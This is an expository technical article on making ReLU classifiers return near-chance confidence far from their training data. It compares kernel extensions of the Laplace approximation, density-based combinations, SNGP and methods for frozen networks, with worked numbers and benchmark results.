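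The main theorem covers ReLU classifiers with any number of classes $K$ and a Gaussian over the weights, assuming linearisation and the multi-class probit formula. For every nonzero input $x$, the probability of each class at $\delta x$ tends to $1/K$ as $\delta\to\infty$. Each mean logit grows at most like $\delta$ and each variance like $\delta^3$, so the corrected logits shrink at least as fast as $\delta/\delta^{3/2}=1/\sqrt\delta$. Since they all tend to zero, the softmax probabilities become equal in the limit.

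For a last-layer Gaussian, the result doesn't depend on either assumption. The logits are already linear in the uncertain weights. In the exact average, the added noise has a standard deviation of order $\delta^{3/2}$, so it eventually becomes much larger than the mean logits and the last-layer noise. Since the added noise is independent and equally large for all classes, each class becomes equally likely to have the largest logit.

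The table shows the two-class confidence, from the probit approximation, for a logit with mean $\delta$.

| $\delta$ | Variance $\delta^2$ | Variance $\delta^3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82.9% | 62.3% |
| 100 | 83.1% | 54.0% |
| 10,000 | 83.1% | 50.4% |

Confidence can converge to one half much more slowly if the kernel is small. In the earlier worked example with two features, the logit at $x=\delta$ had mean $2.82\,\delta$ and variance $0.273\,\delta^2$, and confidence converged to 99.98% far from the data. With $\sigma^2=0.03$, the extension adds a variance of $0.01\,\delta^3$. Confidence at the training input $x=1$ stays at 93.6%, then rises to 99.9% at $\delta=10$ before it starts to fall. It is still 98.2% at $\delta=100$, a hundred times the training input, and falls to 80% at 1,000 and 61% at 10,000.

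### Making predictions

Kristiadi and colleagues also apply the kernel to the network's hidden layers, each with its own $\sigma_l^2$. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the input through the trained network once and record the output of each hidden layer.
2. Standardise the input and these outputs with their means and standard deviations on the training data, evaluate the kernel for each layer, and add up the results to get a variance $s(x)$.
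3. Draw several sets of logits from the Laplace approximation, and add independent Gaussian noise with variance $s(x)$ to every logit.
4. Apply the softmax to each set and average the probabilities.

With two classes and a single logit, the usual probit formula applies with $v+s$ in place of $v$, so no sampling is necessary. The predicted class still doesn't change.

Averaging over too few samples can hide part of the improvement. Kristiadi and colleagues multiplied uniform noise images by 2,000 and showed them to ten-class networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The extension lowered the mean confidence of a whole-network Laplace approximation from 64.5% to 29.9% for CIFAR-10 and from 63.4% to 27.5% for SVHN, both still far above the chance level of 10%. But the researchers averaged over only ten samples, and when ten classes are equally likely, the most frequent one gets about 27.5% of ten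 predictions on average. The networks were therefore close to maximally uncertain, and more samples would have brought the reported confidence closer to 10%.

### Why the hidden layers matter

A kernel on the input alone does little to lower confidence on unfamiliar images with ordinary pixel values. Pixel values can't lie far from their mean, so a photograph of an unfamiliar object gets about as much extra variance as one of a familiar object. Hidden units have no such limit. For a layer whose standardised outputs look like standard normal variables, the average of $|x_i|^3$ is about 1.6. If an unfamiliar image moves one unit in a hundred to 20 standard deviations from its mean, that average rises by about 80.

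The values of $\sigma_l^2$ that Kristiadi and colleagues tuned confirm that the hidden layers are useful. On MNIST, maximising the likelihood of validation labels made the third hidden layer's value about 70,000 times as large as the input's.

The next table compares last-layer Laplace with and without the extension. One version of the extension maximises the validation likelihood, while the other also rewards uncertainty on noise made by shuffling and blurring training images. The false positive rate is the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. All values are percentages.

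| Dataset | False positives: last layer | Extension, likelihood | Extension, noise | Calibration error: last layer | Extension, likelihood | Extension, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 14.0 | 15.8 | 19.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 29.8 | 29.6 | 24.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 12.5 |
| SVHN | 15.7 | 13.8 | 9.6 | 12.9 | 13.1 | 15.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.5 | 65.8 | 63.0 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 15.8 |

About four-fifths of the large improvement on MNIST comes from one test set, uniform noise, where the false positive rate fell from 99.7% to 0.0% with likelihood tuning. The rate also fell clearly on pictures of clothing, from 19.1% to 1.3%, but barely changed on handwritten letters, from 23.3% to 21.9%. The published MNIST averages equal the sum of the five listed rates divided by six. Dividing by five gives 29.8% and 4.7%, so the improvement is just as clear.

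On CIFAR-100, the entire gain with likelihood tuning came from uniform noise, where the rate fell from 47.0% to 24.0%. On the four sets of real images, it stayed the same or rose slightly. Applying the kernel to hidden layers therefore helps only if the unfamiliar images produce unusual hidden outputs, and the photographs in these tests apparently didn't.

### The cost of tuning on outliers

Tuning on noise raised the calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 2.8% to 12.5%. Kristiadi and colleagues explain that one $\sigma_l^2$ per layer can't produce a high variance on outliers and a low variance on nearby training data. The input's $\sigma^2$ rose from 0.0036 to 47. At the higher value, an image whose pixels all lie one standard deviation from their means gets an additional variance of about 16 in every logit. The theory assumes that the extension is negligible at the data, and this no longer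 holds.

More realistic outliers didn't solve this problem. When Kristiadi and colleagues replaced the noise with small ImageNet photographs, the calibration error on CIFAR-10 rose further, to 20.3%. Contrary to what they write, detection improved further only on SVHN and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 the false positive rate rose from 24.2% to 39.5%, worse than without the extension. They recommend likelihood tuning if calibration on familiar data matters more than detecting outliers.

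### Attaching a density model

A classifier can also fall back on equal probabilities wherever a separate model finds that training data are unlikely. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, fit one density $p_{\text{in}}$ to the training inputs and another, $p_{\text{out}}$, to a broad collection of other images. They combine the densities with the network's own probabilities $p_{\text{net}}$:

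$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p_{\text{net}}(y\mid x)+\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

The constant $\lambda$ is the assumed ratio of unfamiliar to familiar inputs, here set to 1. Both densities are mixtures of 100 Gaussians, and every Gaussian in $p_{\text{out}}$ is wider than every Gaussian in $p_{\text{in}}$. Therefore, far from the data, $p_{\text{in}}$ becomes negligible compared with $p_{\text{out}}$, and each class gets a probability close to $1/K$.

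Suppose there is one input, ten classes, and a single Gaussian in each density, both centred at zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. Even if the network is completely certain, the combined confidence is 38% at a distance of 2 and 10.4% at a distance of 4. The combined confidence approaches the 10% chance level much faster than with the infinite-feature extension, because the ratio of the densities falls exponentially with the square of the distance.

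For any $\epsilon>0$, Meinke and Hein give an explicit distance beyond which confidence is at most $(1+\epsilon)/K$. They also bound the confidence over an entire ball around an input, which protects against an attacker who searches the ball for a confident prediction. In balls around noise images where the bound was 1.1 times chance level, they searched for inputs with higher confidence than the median for familiar images. On all five datasets, the search succeeded every time for an ordinary network and never for their method.

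The published method trains the classifier and both densities together, using 80 million small images from the web as outliers. Its test error was 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and 25.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 5.6% and 23.3% for an ordinary network. But the proof holds for any classifier, so someone could fit the two densities separately, leave a trained network frozen, and keep the guarantee. The predicted class would stay the same, because the formula mixes the network's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class.

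The density model seems to matter less for unfamiliar images of ordinary size. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers, AUROC was 95.8% with ordinary training and 98.2% with this method. Outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about the same web images but has no density model, reached 98.8%. But every search near noise found confident predictions by the outlier exposure network, so the densities were necessary for the guarantee.

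Another approach puts the density on learned features. In a Posterior Network, as *probly* (2026) describes it, an encoder maps the input to a feature vector, and a flexible density model describes these vectors for each class. The densities determine the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities, so a low density means little evidence for any class. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), which predicts how single cells respond to treatments, restates a theorem for a related model, the Natural Posterior Network. Under this theorem, the evidence from a network with a ReLU encoder tends to zero along almost every ray if the density has bounded derivatives and the encoder's matrix in each linear region has independent rows. The second condition ensures that the features change as the input does, and it fails in a region where a feature is constant. Both kinds of network must be trained with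 the new output layer.

### Building distance into the last layer

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) proposes SNGP, which replaces a network's last layer with a Gaussian process. Its kernel, $\exp(-\|h-h'\|^2/2)$, makes the outputs for two inputs nearly independent if their hidden representations $h$ and $h'$ are far apart. Far from all training representations, an exact Gaussian process with this kernel would return to its prior, which has a mean of zero and the same variance for every class, so its confidence would be $1/K$ for $K$ classes.

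For speed, SNGP approximates the kernel with $D$ random features,

$$\phi(h)=\sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(Wh+b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ stay fixed at random values. It then fits a Laplace approximation to the output weights, with a prior variance of one and the usual $p(1-p)\,\phi\phi^\top$ curvature. SNGP is therefore a last-layer Laplace approximation with bounded features, in a network trained for that purpose.

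Because these features are bounded, the logits are too, and confidence can't approach one. But the approximation no longer brings confidence back to chance level. Along a ray where $h$ moves in a straight line, each logit is a finite sum of cosines in $\delta$. Unless it is constant, such a sum doesn't converge as $\delta$ grows, and it keeps returning close to its earlier values. Liu and colleagues don't prove a limit of $1/K$ for the network they run. A longer paper on the method, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), describes the goal as a simple, practical baseline rather than an accurate approximation of the exact Gaussian process.

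Liu and colleagues do prove a result about the hidden layers. A residual block adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input. If no correction changes by more than $\alpha$ times the change in its input, with $\alpha<1$, then $L$ blocks multiply distances by a factor between $(1-\alpha)^L$ and $(1+\alpha)^L$, so two different inputs can't end up with the same representation. To enforce the condition on $\alpha$, they use spectral normalisation, which shrinks a weight matrix whenever its largest singular value exceeds a bound.

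The guarantee is loose. For 12 blocks and $\alpha=0.5$, the factor can be anywhere between 0.0002 and 130. The proof also requires a bound below 1, but developers may set it higher. The benchmark in *probly* uses 6. Liu and colleagues leave the bound adjustable because dropout and batch normalisation also rescale the blocks.

SNGP still worked well in experiments. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were used to detect house numbers as unfamiliar inputs, the area under the precision-recall curve (higher is better) was 0.781 for an ordinary network, 0.964 for an ensemble of ten and 0.990 for SNGP. With the Gaussian process layer but no spectral normalisation, it was 0.976, so most of the gain over the ordinary network didn't require distance-preserving hidden layers. SNGP took 6.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.9 for one ordinary network and 38.1 for the ensemble.

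More recent evidence also leaves the role of distance unclear. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026), uncertainty from a variant of SNGP had a correlation of 0.65 with the benchmark's reference value, compared with 0.38 for deep kernel learning, which also puts a Gaussian process on learned features. According to the paper, spectral normalisation both preserves distances and regularises the network, so either effect could explain the difference.

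Near the data, variance may grow with distance even without retraining. Wilson and colleagues trained a small network on three clusters of points in the plane, then added their last-layer posterior. They found that its variance grew with distance from the data, as SNGP's did. They tested only up to one unit beyond the data, so the result doesn't show what happens as distance goes to infinity.

Cinquin and Pförtner (2024), in *FSP-Laplace*, instead put the Gaussian process in the prior. They train the network under this prior on functions, which can express properties such as smoothness or periodicity, and then fit a Laplace approximation to the linearised model. The prior changes the training objective, and with a ReLU network the variance still grows at order $\delta^2$ because there are finitely many Gaussian weights.

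### Methods for frozen networks

Several recent methods avoid retraining. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) looks for an intermediate layer of an existing network that already preserves distances well enough. It projects that layer's output to fewer dimensions and attaches a new output layer, such as SNGP's Gaussian process or a Gaussian mixture. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) places Gaussian processes on the activations inside a frozen network. It keeps the network's mean prediction and takes only one pass per input.

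In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg rate single-pass distance-aware methods among the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, though these methods need little computation. But any guarantee about distance between features carries over to inputs only if the features keep moving away from the training features as the input moves away from the training data. The infinite-feature extension avoids this condition by applying one of its kernels directly to the input.

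A system that can decline to answer may not need corrected probabilities. Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, measure how far an image lies from the training data in a network's feature space and filter out predictions in low-density regions, without retraining. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) uses the distance to the nearest training example in feature space and sets the rejection rule with extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations. Its guarantee covers the detection of adversarial examples whose perturbation exceeds a minimum size, which is a different property from low confidence far from the training data.

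### Choosing how fast uncertainty should grow

The regression experiments of Kristiadi and colleagues show that the added variance doesn't come from the data. They fitted a Gaussian process model to four datasets, on house prices, concrete, energy use and wine, and tested it on random inputs about 2,000 standard deviations from the mean. The error bars were between 1.0 and 3.1 without the extension, and between 1,931 and 1,974 with it. With their setting of $\sigma^2=0.001$, the kernel alone gives error bars of about 2,000 at that distance, whatever the dataset.

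Liu and colleagues argue for chance level as the target. They treat prediction as a game in which nature may pick any label distribution for inputs outside the training domain, and they look for the strategy with the best worst-case score. Under both the Brier score and the log score, that strategy gives all classes the same probability on those inputs. They assume that nothing learned from the training data carries over.

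Stronger assumptions can justify more confidence. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) derives limits on a network's error that grow with distance from the training data. A simple version assumes that the true function and the network can't change faster than a known rate. Training examples can show that an assumed rate is too low, but they can't prove that it holds everywhere.

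In the infinite-feature extension, $\sigma^2$ controls how far from the data confidence falls to a given level. Far from the data, the corrected logit depends on the product $\sigma^2\delta$, so dividing $\sigma^2$ by 100 makes that distance 100 times larger. In the two-feature worked example, a confidence of 60% at $x=20$ requires $\sigma^2=18$, which also lowers confidence at the training input $x=1$ from 93.6% to 82%. The cubic spline kernel can avoid this side effect if its first feature switches on at the edge of the training data instead of at zero. With a starting point of 1, the variance is $\sigma^2(x-1)^3/3$, and $\sigma^2=21.5$ gives 60% at $x=20$ without changing the prediction at $x=1$.
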